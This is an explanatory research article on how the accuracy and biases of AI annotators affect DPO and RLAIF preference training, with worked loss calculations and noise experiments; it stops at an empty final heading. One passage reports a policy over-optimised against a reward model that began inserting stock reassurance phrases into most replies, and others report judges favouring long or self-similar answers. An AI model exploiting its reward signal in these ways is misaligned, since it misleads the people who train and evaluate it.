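# How much preference fine-tuning depends on the quality of the AI annotator

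## How AI annotators are used in preference training

Preference fine-tuning comes late in a language model's training, when the model can already produce fluent text and follow simple instructions. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, and an annotator marks the better response in each pair. The developers then train the model, which researchers call the policy, to be more likely to produce responses like the marked ones.

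The first annotators were people, but since 2022 developers have handed much of the work to AI systems. The AI annotator may be a large commercial model such as OpenAI's GPT-4, a smaller open model that anyone can download, or a reward model, which is a network trained to give each response a numerical score. These annotators differ widely in price, and also in how often they pick the response a careful person would pick. Developers must decide how good an annotator to pay for, and the answer depends on how much a better annotator improves the policy.

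### One prompt through the pipeline

Zephyr-7B, a chat model built by a team at Hugging Face in 2023, is a convenient example because its steps are few and public. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) took its preference data from a collection of about 64,000 prompts described in *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). A prompt in this collection might ask for advice on cleaning a car.

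For each prompt, Cui and colleagues drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B, and had each write an answer. GPT-4 then received the prompt, all four answers and a written scale, and scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a rationale. Tunstall and colleagues averaged each answer's four scores. The answer with the highest average became the chosen response, and one of the other three, picked at random, became the rejected response. With averages of 4.5, 3.75, 3.25 and 2.0, for example, the 4.5 answer would be chosen and the 3.75 answer could be rejected. The team picked at random instead of always rejecting the lowest scorer because this gave more varied pairs and a harder training task.

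This step discards almost all of the annotator's output. The training data don't record whether the chosen answer won by 0.75 points or by 2.5. The order of the three lower answers doesn't matter either, because the rejected answer is picked from them at random. A cheaper annotator could disagree with GPT-4 on every score and still produce the same kind of pairs, as long as it ranked the same answer highest.

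Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the policy on these pairs. The policy here was Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, which the team had first fine-tuned on about 200,000 dialogues from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 then judges the trained model on two benchmarks. On MT-Bench, it scores the model's replies from 1 to 10. On AlpacaEval, it compares the model's replies to 805 prompts with those of an older OpenAI model, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model wins. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, above the 6.86 of Llama2-Chat-70B, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained on a large amount of human feedback. Zephyr's win rate on AlpacaEval was slightly lower than that model's, at 90.6% against 92.7%.

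### Response generator, annotator, evaluator

This pipeline has three jobs, and in many studies one model does several of them. The response generator writes the answers, the annotator scores or ranks them, and the evaluator assesses the policy after training. For Zephyr, GPT-4 did all the annotation, and it was the only evaluator on the two chat benchmarks. It was also one of the 17 models in the response pool, so if each model was equally likely to be chosen, GPT-4 wrote one of the four answers for nearly a quarter of the prompts. An improvement in Zephyr's score could therefore come from GPT-4's labels, from the answers that GPT-4 and other strong models wrote, or from the policy having learned the preferences of the model that evaluated it. Tunstall and colleagues say their main limitation is using GPT-4 as the evaluator, since it is known to favour models distilled from it and long answers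 that may be wrong.

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three roles: the teacher writes target answers, the critic annotates preferences, and the evaluator judges the trained model. The study used the same model and prompt template for the critic and evaluator so that training and testing would reward the same preferences. This suits the paper's question of whether AI feedback adds anything to plain imitation of a strong model. It would bias a comparison between GPT-4 and a cheaper annotator, however, because with GPT-4 as evaluator, only the policy trained on GPT-4's labels would be judged by its own annotator.

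A policy's measured win rate can depend heavily on the evaluator. Cui and colleagues trained a policy and had GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet (an Anthropic model) and three human judges assess the same 266 comparisons with baseline models. Averaged over three test sets, the policy's win rate was 67.3% according to GPT-4, 76.1% according to Claude and 64.3% according to the human majority. The evaluators differed more on UltraChat prompts, where people preferred the policy in 46.3% of cases, GPT-4 in 61.0% and Claude in 73.5%. On Evol-Instruct, people instead favoured the policy most, at 68.1%, compared with 57.1% for GPT-4 and 59.6% for Claude. When a single model is the evaluator, a difference of a few points between two annotators could therefore easily be an artefact of that model.

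Studies also differ in which model generates the responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard recipe in which both answers come from the policy before training. UltraFeedback takes them from other models. Sharma, Keh and colleagues paired one answer from the teacher with one from the policy because they found this produced better models.

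### From a marked pair to a changed model

DPO rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of comparisons. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), a number for how good it is, and that the rewards fix the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / ( exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂) ) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

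Here exp is the exponential function, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on their difference.

Before DPO, developers used this formula in two stages. They fitted a reward model to the labelled pairs. Then they used reinforcement learning to find a policy whose responses scored highly, with a penalty for straying from the model they had started from, the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the two stages collapse into one. The policy that does best on the penalised objective, π*, satisfies

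r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

where π(y|x) is the probability that a model gives to response y after prompt x, π₀ is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and very expensive to estimate. But it depends on the prompt alone, so two responses to one prompt share it and it drops out of the difference between their rewards. What remains goes into the Bradley-Terry formula and gives the DPO loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ it is

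loss = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

and training minimises its average over all pairs.

The car-cleaning pair can illustrate the loss, with β = 0.1 as in Zephyr and invented probabilities. The example uses natural logarithms because the probability of a whole response is tiny. The reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −120 and the rejected answer −110. It doesn't matter that the rejected answer starts out more probable, because the loss depends only on changes from the reference. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. After some training, the policy gives the chosen answer −115 and the rejected answer −118, so the log ratios are +5 and −8. Multiplying them by β gives +0.5 and −0.8, a difference of 1.3. Since σ(1.3) = 0.786, the loss has fallen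 to 0.241.

In the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive, each pair is weighted by σ of the difference with its sign reversed, which is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.214 once the difference reaches 1.3. At the start, a wrong label would push the policy as strongly as a correct one, but in the wrong direction. If the policy had already learned from other pairs to put the better answer 1.3 ahead, the wrong label would produce a loss of 1.541 and a weight of 0.786, more than three times the weight of the correct label. A correct label on a hard pair can produce the same loss and weight, so the loss alone can't be used to tell the two apart.

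Standard DPO also gives a pair no extra weight when one response is much better than the other. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang et al., 2025) lists several variants that do use the size of the gap. For example, ODPO requires a wider margin when the annotator's scores for the two responses are further apart. These methods need meaningful scores from the annotator as well as a reliable ranking.

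Models seem to learn something from comparing answers that they don't learn from good examples alone. Tunstall and colleagues' fine-tuned model scored 6.64 on MT-Bench. Another round of imitation training, on the top-scored UltraFeedback answers, lowered its score to 6.19, whereas one round of DPO on UltraFeedback pairs instead raised it to 7.00.

### What an annotator returns

A judge is a language model that assesses responses to a prompt. It can compare two responses or score each one separately, and Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used both methods in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. To compare two responses, they gave the judge a prompt that described the task, presented both candidates and ended where the verdict should come. They then took the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as the next word and rescaled them to sum to one. This produced a soft label, such as 0.6 against 0.4,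 which keeps some of the model's uncertainty. Judges, especially small ones, tend to favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so Lee and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

In the single-score form, the judge gives a response a mark from 1 to 10. Lee and colleagues averaged the ten possible marks, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it, so a judge that put half its probability on 7 and half on 8 would return 7.5. UltraFeedback uses a variant in which the judge sees all four responses at once and scores them from 1 to 5. Scoring takes fewer calls when there are several responses, since one call can rank four, while pairwise judging would need six comparisons, or twelve if each pair is judged in both orders.

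A reward model outputs a single score and no text. It is typically a language model with an added output layer, trained on pairs that another annotator has already labelled. Two open examples are ArmoRM, which combines scores for several qualities into one, and UltraRM, which Cui and colleagues built from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and trained partly on GPT-4's UltraFeedback scores. A policy trained on UltraRM's scores therefore learns indirectly from GPT-4's judgements, along with any errors the smaller model adds.

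A model trained with DPO can itself serve as an annotator, because its implicit reward, β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), scores any response y. In the worked example, the two implicit rewards are +0.5 and −0.8. Scoring responses this way requires no extra training, and some methods use the margin between the scores to select informative pairs. However, Liu and colleagues report in their survey that the implicit reward performs worse than a separately trained reward model on data unlike the training data.

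### Labels before training and during it

UltraFeedback is an example of offline feedback. The annotator labels a fixed set of responses once, and training uses those labels unchanged. Anyone can reuse such a dataset without paying for annotation again. However, as the policy trains, its responses become less like those in the dataset, so the labels become less informative about them.

With online feedback, the annotator assesses the policy's newest responses during training. Liu and colleagues describe two such methods. In one, a language model labels new response pairs for DPO. In the other, self-rewarding training, the policy scores its own responses on a five-point scale. They treat active learning separately, as a method in which developers request labels only where they expect them to be most informative, for example where the model is most uncertain.

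Reinforcement learning with a reward model combines the two arrangements. The reward model is trained on labels collected before the run, then scores new responses throughout it. Lee and colleagues point out that the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses move away from those it was trained on. To avoid this, they dropped the reward model and had the judge score each new response directly.

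In offline training, a wrong label does not lead to more wrong labels, but in online training the policy can move towards whatever the annotator overrates, and the annotator will keep rewarding it. Anthropic researchers saw a similar effect in 2022 in a policy they had trained too long against a reward model built partly on AI labels. The policy began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts.

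### From human labels to GPT-4

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, to train an assistant that was harmless without constantly refusing to engage. The researchers kept human labels for helpfulness, with 135,296 comparisons, and used a language model to generate 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. The model received a conversation, two possible replies and one of 16 written principles, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful reply. The researchers turned its probabilities for options A and B into a soft label, which worked much better than a hard label of 0 or 1. They trained a reward model on both sets of comparisons, then used it to train the assistant with reinforcement learning.

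Crowdworkers judged the resulting policy more harmless than one trained on human labels for harm. Part of that advantage probably came from a change in instructions. The workers who produced the human labels had tended to reward evasive replies, whereas the later evaluators were told to prefer replies that explained an objection. The study therefore doesn't show how AI and human labels compare under the same instructions.

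In work first circulated in 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google compared AI feedback with human feedback. They trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, used each to train a small policy, and asked people to evaluate the results. The baseline was the same small model, fine-tuned on example responses but without preference training. On summarisation, people preferred the AI-feedback policy to the baseline 71% of the time and the human-feedback policy 73% of the time. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. The difference between the two policies was not statistically significant on either task. On harmless dialogue, people rated 88% of the AI-feedback policy's replies harmless, against 76% for human feedback and 64% for the baseline.

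UltraFeedback and Zephyr brought the method to open models in late 2023. Cui and colleagues argued that human labelling was too slow and expensive for open-source groups. Their dataset, UltraFeedback, had 255,864 scored responses and was larger than any public preference dataset they compared it with. Zephyr then showed that a small team could use such data to train a competitive chat model in a few hours on 16 GPUs. By early 2024, Sharma and colleagues described it as widespread practice to use GPT-4 as the annotator for models trained on example answers from GPT-3.5.

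GPT-4 labels cost much less than human ones. Lee and colleagues estimated that a summarisation label cost $0.06 with GPT-4, including showing it the summaries in both orders, and $0.67 with a human annotator. At those 2023 prices, 100,000 labels cost about $6,000 instead of $67,000. GPT-4 was still expensive compared with running a model on one's own hardware, especially for online training, where every run needs new labels. Cui and colleagues' reinforcement-learning run had 80 rounds of 512 responses, which required 40,960 scores, and a second run with different settings would have needed as many again.

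Licence terms gave another reason to use open models, since a commercial provider can restrict the use of its model's output for training other models. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom worked at Toyota Research Institute, noted that they used GPT-4 and Claude data only for scientific evaluation and that the institute used no data from OpenAI or Anthropic internally. A hosted model can also change without notice, while a downloaded copy of an open model stays the same. Lee and colleagues warn that others may not be able to reproduce their labels exactly, because the PaLM 2 models on Google's cloud service are subject to change.

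### Three meanings of annotator quality

Whether a cheaper substitute is good enough depends on what "good" means, and the literature uses the word in three ways.

One measure of an AI annotator's quality is how often it agrees with people. Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs and found that GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time and with the majority of the three 68.6% of the time. The students agreed with one another only 55% to 58% of the time. Lee and colleagues report 78.0% agreement for PaLM 2 Large on summaries. These results do not show that PaLM 2 was the better annotator, because the two studies measured agreement differently. Cui and colleagues counted ties as a possible verdict, so guessing would score 33%. Lee and colleagues allowed no ties, so guessing would score 50%, and they kept only summary pairs on which the human label was confident.

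Another measure of annotator quality is the score on a judging benchmark, a fixed set of pairs with known answers. Bai and colleagues used an early benchmark of 438 questions on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They wrote 217 of these as new questions because models were already choosing correctly on well over 90% of the older 221. A benchmark makes annotators easy to compare, but its creators choose the pairs, which may be easier or harder than those a policy produces during training.

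The remaining meaning of annotator quality is the quality of the resulting model, which is what developers ultimately care about. Measuring it requires a full training run for each annotator and an evaluator that is not one of the annotators. Agreement and benchmark scores take far less work to obtain, and people use them to choose annotators. The question is how much worse the trained model gets when the annotator's scores are lower.

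An experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that more accurate labels do not improve the policy at a fixed rate. They had one AI judge label the same summaries under two different prompts. The more detailed prompt raised the judge's agreement with people from 76.1% to 78.0%, and human evaluators preferred the resulting policy in 59% of comparisons, or 55% after a correction for length. But the reward model trained on the better labels matched held-out human preferences less often, 74.2% of the time compared with 77.9% for the other. Lee and colleagues concluded that one can judge a reward model's usefulness only by training a policy on it and having people evaluate the result.

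## What random and systematic labelling errors do to training

Cheaper annotators usually mislabel more pairs, but the harm to the policy also depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. Mistakes unrelated to the content of the responses largely cancel out over a large enough dataset. If an annotator keeps making the same mistake, such as marking the longer answer as the better one, the policy learns to make it too.

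### Random flips and the gradient

Suppose a share e of the pairs carry reversed labels, and chance alone decides which ones. At the start of DPO training every pair has the same weight, so a pair that would contribute a gradient g with the correct label contributes exactly −g with the wrong one. Its expected contribution is

(1 − e) · g + e · (−g) = (1 − 2e) · g

With a quarter of the labels wrong, half of the clean gradient remains. With 40% wrong, only a fifth remains.

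Larger training steps can compensate for the smaller average gradient that random label flips cause, but they also amplify the random variation between pairs. That variation stays about as large as before, because a flip changes the sign of a pair's contribution but not its size. Averaging over n pairs reduces the variation by a factor of √n, so if a fraction e of the labels is flipped, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to (1 − 2e)√n. Matching the ratio for clean labels therefore takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs.

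| Annotator accuracy | Share of wrong labels, e | Gradient remaining, 1 − 2e | Pairs needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 2.8 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 6.3 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 25 |
| 55% | 0.45 | 0.10 | 100 |

Losing a few points of accuracy does little harm at first but a great deal near 50%. At 60.6% agreement, which one annotator with only 125 million parameters reached, the factor is about 22.

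Inattention can cause errors like these. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a human annotator who judges some pairs carefully and picks at random on the rest. If the annotator guesses on 40% of pairs and labels the others correctly, 20% of the labels will be wrong.

### Weaker preferences with the same sign

As training goes on, wrong labels gain weight and correct ones lose it, until the two balance. Take a group of similar pairs in which careful annotators would prefer response A 90% of the time. If chance then flips 30% of the labels, A wins

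0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

of the comparisons in the data, and the policy settles where its own predicted preference is 0.66. The matching difference in reward is the log-odds of the preference, ln( p / (1 − p) ), which falls from 2.20 to 0.66. With β = 0.1, the log ratios of the two responses end up 6.6 apart instead of 22.

As long as the error rate e is below 0.5, the log-odds keep their sign, so the policy still favours the right response but moves less far from the reference model. Strong preferences shrink the most, because with 30% of labels flipped no response can win more than 70% of its comparisons. A true preference of 0.99 becomes 0.696, and its log-odds fall from 4.60 to 0.83, not far above the 0.66 that a true preference of 0.9 has after the same flipping. Training therefore preserves much less of the difference between strong and very strong preferences.

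This calculation assumes that the policy learns the average over many similar pairs, which is a favourable case. A network that memorises individual labels will memorise the wrong ones too.

### Experiments with injected noise

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how labelling errors affect preference fine-tuning by adding errors to correct labels. They used two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue. For each task, they trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth, or gold reward. They then generated eight responses to each prompt with a 770-million-parameter T5 model and grouped the responses at random into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with the gold reward model, corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels,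 and trained the T5 model on the result with DPO. They also used the gold reward model to compare the trained model's responses with those of the model before DPO. They repeated the experiment five to ten times with different random seeds.

Below a noise rate of 0.3, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 0.4, ten more points of noise could lower it by 20 to 30. Training still helped at a noise rate of 0.45, where the policy won more than half of its comparisons with the starting model. At 0.5, where the labels carry no information, the policy lost more often than it won. The sample-size formula suggests a similar pattern. Compared with noise-free labels, training needs 6.3 times as many pairs at a noise rate of 0.3, 25 times as many at 0.4 and 100 times as many at 0.45.

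Gao and colleagues also collected published error rates and found that 20% to 40% of the labels in common use disagree with the reference. PaLM 2 Large matched human labels on 78% of summary pairs in experiments by Lee and colleagues, which would put it on the flatter part of the curve. An annotator with an error rate close to 40% would be near the steep part, where a small further loss of accuracy matters much more.

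This was an early result from a single, small policy model. Moderate random noise was also tolerable in later experiments, but the size of the performance loss varied. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) reports DPO win rates averaged over ten seeds. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (Anthropic HH), the win rate fell from 84.5% with no added noise to 81.8% with 20% of labels flipped and 79.6% with 40% flipped. On a second dataset, it fell from 60.3% to 58.3% and then 55.5%. These losses are small, but the tests stopped at 40%, about where the steep decline began in the 2024 experiment. By contrast, *TLRS-DPO* (2026) reports that flipping 20% of the labels lowered plain DPO's performance on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 8.7%.

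### Correcting the loss for a known error rate

A developer who knows the error rate can build it into the loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the DPO loss on each pair with

corrected loss = [ (1 − e) · loss(label as given) − e · loss(label reversed) ] / (1 − 2e)

In the car-cleaning example, after some training, the loss was 0.241 with the correct label and 1.541 with the wrong one. With e = 0.3, the corrected loss is −0.734 if the given label is right and 2.516 if it is wrong. Since the label is right 70% of the time, the average corrected loss is 0.7 × (−0.734) + 0.3 × 2.516 = 0.241, the same as the loss with the correct label. Training on the corrected loss therefore pushes the model towards the full preference instead of the shrunken one.

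However, the correction can't restore the information that the flips destroyed. The two possible losses are now 3.25 apart instead of 1.30, so each pair gives a noisier signal. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the corrected method needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, the same factor as in the gradient calculation. The proof applies to a simplified class of policies and requires responses that cover the relevant features well.

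In the main test, a small language model, GPT-2 Large, learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. With 40% of the labels flipped, the average reward after 1,000 steps was 0.88 for DPO and 0.99 for the corrected method, which equalled DPO on clean labels. Conservative DPO, an older variant that adds the reversed-label loss instead of subtracting it, reached only 0.83. The researchers also trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic HH. The true error rate in that dataset is unknown, so they first tried several assumed rates on a smaller model and chose 0.1. The corrected method improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO.

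The advantage has not appeared in every experiment. In the ten-seed experiments in *On Symmetric Losses*, the corrected method did no better than plain DPO at any noise rate. With 40% of labels flipped, the two methods' win rates were 79.7% and 79.6% on Anthropic HH, and 55.2% and 55.5% on the other dataset. Another method, ROPO, did somewhat better, at 81.2% and 58.4%. ROPO, as described in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), gives less weight to pairs on which the model is very uncertain and filters out those likely to be mislabelled. Protecting against noise can also hurt performance when there is little of it. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), the robust variants tended to do worse than the baselines at the lower of two noise levels but overtook plain DPO at the higher one.

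The corrected loss also assumes the same error rate for every pair, but real annotators are more accurate on some pairs than on others.

### How label errors go unnoticed

Developers often don't know how many of their labels are wrong, and the usual checks can miss many errors. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) investigated this using choice blindness, a method from psychology in which a researcher secretly swaps the option a person has chosen and asks them to explain their choice. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the response the worker had rejected and described it as their choice. The workers noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps.

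Wu then told 15 language models that they had chosen the opposite response. With their original reasoning still in the conversation, nine of the models accepted the false statement in no more than 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. When the models had given only a label and no reasoning, acceptance rose significantly in four of them, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. These tests suggest that asking an annotator to confirm or justify its old labels is an unreliable way to find errors. They don't measure how many labels are wrong in practice, because an ordinary pipeline doesn't misreport an annotator's choices back to it.

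The same study trained reward models on 160,800 human-labelled pairs from Anthropic HH after flipping different shares of the labels. For a model with 86 million parameters, accuracy on held-out pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30%. The average difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster. It halved when 16.3% of the labels were flipped, compared with 32.6% for a model with two billion parameters. These results fit the calculation for random flips, in which preferences weaken before they reverse, and a developer who checked only accuracy would see little sign of that weakening.

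The data already contained errors before the extra labels were flipped, and Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of labels were wrong. If the two sets of errors are independent, the fraction of the gradient that remains is the product of the fractions that would remain under each set alone. For example, if 15% of labels are already wrong and an experimenter flips 20% of all the labels at random, 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 of the gradient remains, the same as with 29% of labels wrong.

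To see whether the weaker reward signal affected the responses people would get, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model select the best. A reward model trained on the unflipped labels served as the gold standard. Selecting with a model trained on clean labels raised the gold score by 0.335, while selecting with one trained on half-flipped labels brought no improvement. Yet the score each model gave its own selection rose as it had more responses to choose from. The highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of any eight among them, whatever the scores measure, so a rising score from the annotator is no evidence that the responses are getting better.

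UltraFeedback contained errors that nobody noticed for months. According to Wu, a bug had distorted its scores, and correcting them changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand.

### Mistakes on close pairs

An annotator usually labels obvious pairs correctly and makes most of its mistakes on close ones. The experiments so far suggest that these mistakes do more than slight harm to training, even though neither response in a close pair is much better than the other.

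Gao and colleagues tested random label flips and two kinds of noise that fall mainly on close pairs. In the first of these two, the chance of a correct label rose with the difference in gold reward, from near 50% for a close pair to near 100% for a very uneven one. In the second, they added a random error to the score of each response, as an imprecise reward model might. All three kinds of noise did similar harm at the same overall noise rate. This may be partly because the study measured harm by win rate, which counts a narrow defeat as a full defeat, so small misjudgements can lower the win rate as much as large ones.

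Where the errors fell did affect whether the researchers could remove them. When errors were concentrated in close pairs, discarding those pairs lowered the noise rate and improved the trained policy, even though it removed more than half of the data. Discarding close pairs didn't help when the flips were random, because the remaining pairs had the same error rate. In both cases the researchers used the gold reward model to identify close pairs, whereas a developer would have to use a less reliable estimate.

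Wu found that reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward differences nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing them on the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. The 86-million-parameter model's preferences differed from the clean model's on 40% of the test pairs in the first case and 23% in the second. Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns a disproportionate amount from close pairs.

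It may matter as much that Wu reversed the labels on all the close pairs. An annotator that can't tell two responses apart guesses, and gets about half of these pairs wrong. Guesses cancel out on average, but consistently reversed labels train the model to prefer the worse response. The experiment is therefore a poor model of an annotator that is merely unsure, and a better model of one that settles close pairs by a misleading rule, such as picking the longer answer. A small difference in score also doesn't prove that two responses are equally good, since one may contain a subtle error that only a stronger annotator would catch.

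### Errors that follow a pattern

Suppose one annotator labels 60% of pairs correctly and makes its mistakes at random, while another always marks the longer answer as better, which is also right 60% of the time. With about 25 times as many pairs, the first annotator can provide as strong a signal as clean labels. More pairs from the second only train the policy to favour longer answers more strongly. Both annotators have the same accuracy, so a developer can't tell from an accuracy score which one is safe to use.

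*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) includes a direct comparison of random and patterned errors. The study trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model, on Anthropic HH after flipping labels either at random or depending on the length of the responses. It then measured reward accuracy, the share of test pairs that the trained model's implicit reward ranks correctly. The results for DPO were:

| Labels flipped | Random flips | Length-dependent flips |
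|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of the labels according to length reduced reward accuracy more than flipping 40% at random. Training methods that tolerate random noise gave limited protection. Dr.DPO, one such method, scored 64.2% with 20% random flips but only 49.2% with 20% length-dependent flips, slightly worse than guessing. The figures don't fall steadily as the noise increases, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the two kinds of error is large at every noise rate. Reward accuracy measures how well a model ranks responses rather than how well it writes them.

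Random errors alone can make a reward model depend more on length. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of the labels flipped at random. As labels become less informative about content, a model may rely more on simple features that still weakly predict them.

Style causes similar problems, and cheap annotators can inherit them from expensive ones. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, fine-tuned two Mistral 7B judges, one on GPT-4's judgements and the other on GPT-3.5's. They tested both on pairs in which GPT-4 had written a deliberately flawed response and another model had written a better one. The judge trained on GPT-4's judgements chose the better response 18.2% of the time, compared with 26.9% for the judge trained on GPT-3.5's.

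On ordinary benchmarks, by contrast, the GPT-4-trained judge matched human preferences slightly more often, with 58.3% accuracy against 56.5% on one set and 70.0% against 69.5% on another. A developer choosing between the two by benchmark score would pick the one with the stronger bias towards GPT-4's writing. Still, the choice of teacher can't explain most of the failure on GPT-4's flawed answers. Both judges scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, so those answers were evidently persuasive whichever teacher was used.

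The judge picked up bias from the written explanations as well as the labels. The researchers repeated the test using only training examples where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had chosen the same response, so the judges differed only in the explanations they learned from. The GPT-4-trained judge still did worse on the flawed answers, at 18.0% against 23.0% for the GPT-3.5-trained judge. In one example, GPT-4 gave credit for citations and depth, which are typical of its own answers, and the judge trained on its explanations valued the same features but missed that a response was off topic.

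Human reference labels don't solve the problem, because people also make systematic errors. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that annotators' inconsistencies in two datasets tended in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. An AI annotator can therefore agree closely with people partly by repeating their biases.

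### Evaluators that share the annotator's bias

An evaluator can expose an annotator's bias only if it doesn't share that bias. Suppose an annotator that favours long answers trains a policy whose true quality rises by 0.2 on the Bradley-Terry reward scale and whose answers become much longer. A more careful annotator trains a policy whose quality rises by 0.4 with no change in length. An unbiased evaluator would prefer the first policy in 45% of comparisons. An evaluator that gives the longer answers a bonus of 0.5 would score the two gains as 0.7 and 0.4 and prefer the first policy in 57% of comparisons, making the worse policy appear better.

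*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an evaluator favours models that it helped to train. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each wrote responses to 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned one copy of Mistral 7B on each set. Both teachers then compared the two copies. On average, a copy's win rate according to its own teacher was 23.6% higher than its average win rate from the two teachers, a figure the researchers call the leakage score. If the copies each had an average win rate of 50%, each would have won 61.8% of comparisons according to its own teacher and 38.2% according to the other.

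The copies had learned by imitation, however, and most of the effect disappeared when the teachers only labelled pairs. In that experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral on human-written data, then trained it with DPO on preferences from either GPT-4o or Gemini. The leakage score was 5.2%, which corresponds to win rates of about 52.6% and 47.4%. The score was 7.7% on Arena-Hard but 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the experiment covered only one pair of annotators and one small policy. Still, a difference of about five points could change the outcome of a close comparison between annotators.

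Using a different model as the evaluator doesn't always remove the problem. In the imitation experiments, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro still favoured copies that had learned from closely related models, with a leakage score of 8.9%, compared with 2.8% for older models from the same companies. The effect didn't appear in every case, as the score for the Mistral copies was −0.1% between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

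Much of the bias seems to come from style. The evaluators could not reliably recognise responses from the models they had taught, but a small classifier identified which of three models had written a response 82.4% of the time. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses to remove their distinctive style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

A policy trained on GPT-4's labels has an advantage over one trained on a cheaper annotator's labels when GPT-4 is also the evaluator. But if the cheaper annotator is a reward model trained on GPT-4's judgements, both policies may have learned GPT-4's biases, and the evaluation won't detect the harm to either.

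Noise experiments have a related limitation. Gao and colleagues used the same gold reward model to create the correct labels and to evaluate the trained policies. This is reasonable for measuring the effect of flipping labels, but if the gold model overrates long summaries, for example, both the "correct" labels and the evaluation will favour them.

Human labels can help correct an AI evaluator as well as replace it. Li and colleagues collected human-labelled comparisons in which one response came from a model related to GPT-4, and measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured the related model than the other model. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a held-out set reduced this difference from 17.8 to 7.3 percentage points. Prompting GPT-4 to avoid the bias did not reduce the difference, which was 18.3 points.

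## Comparing strong and weak prompted judges in the same pipeline

The most direct way to measure how much the annotator matters is to train the same policy several times on the same prompts and responses, changing only the language model that judges the responses. Two experiments, one from 2023 and one from 2024, found small differences between the resulting policies. The 2023 experiment included a much weaker judge, but its human evaluation was too noisy to rule out a modest loss from using that judge. The 2024 experiment compared only fairly strong judges.

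### PaLM 2 judges of different sizes

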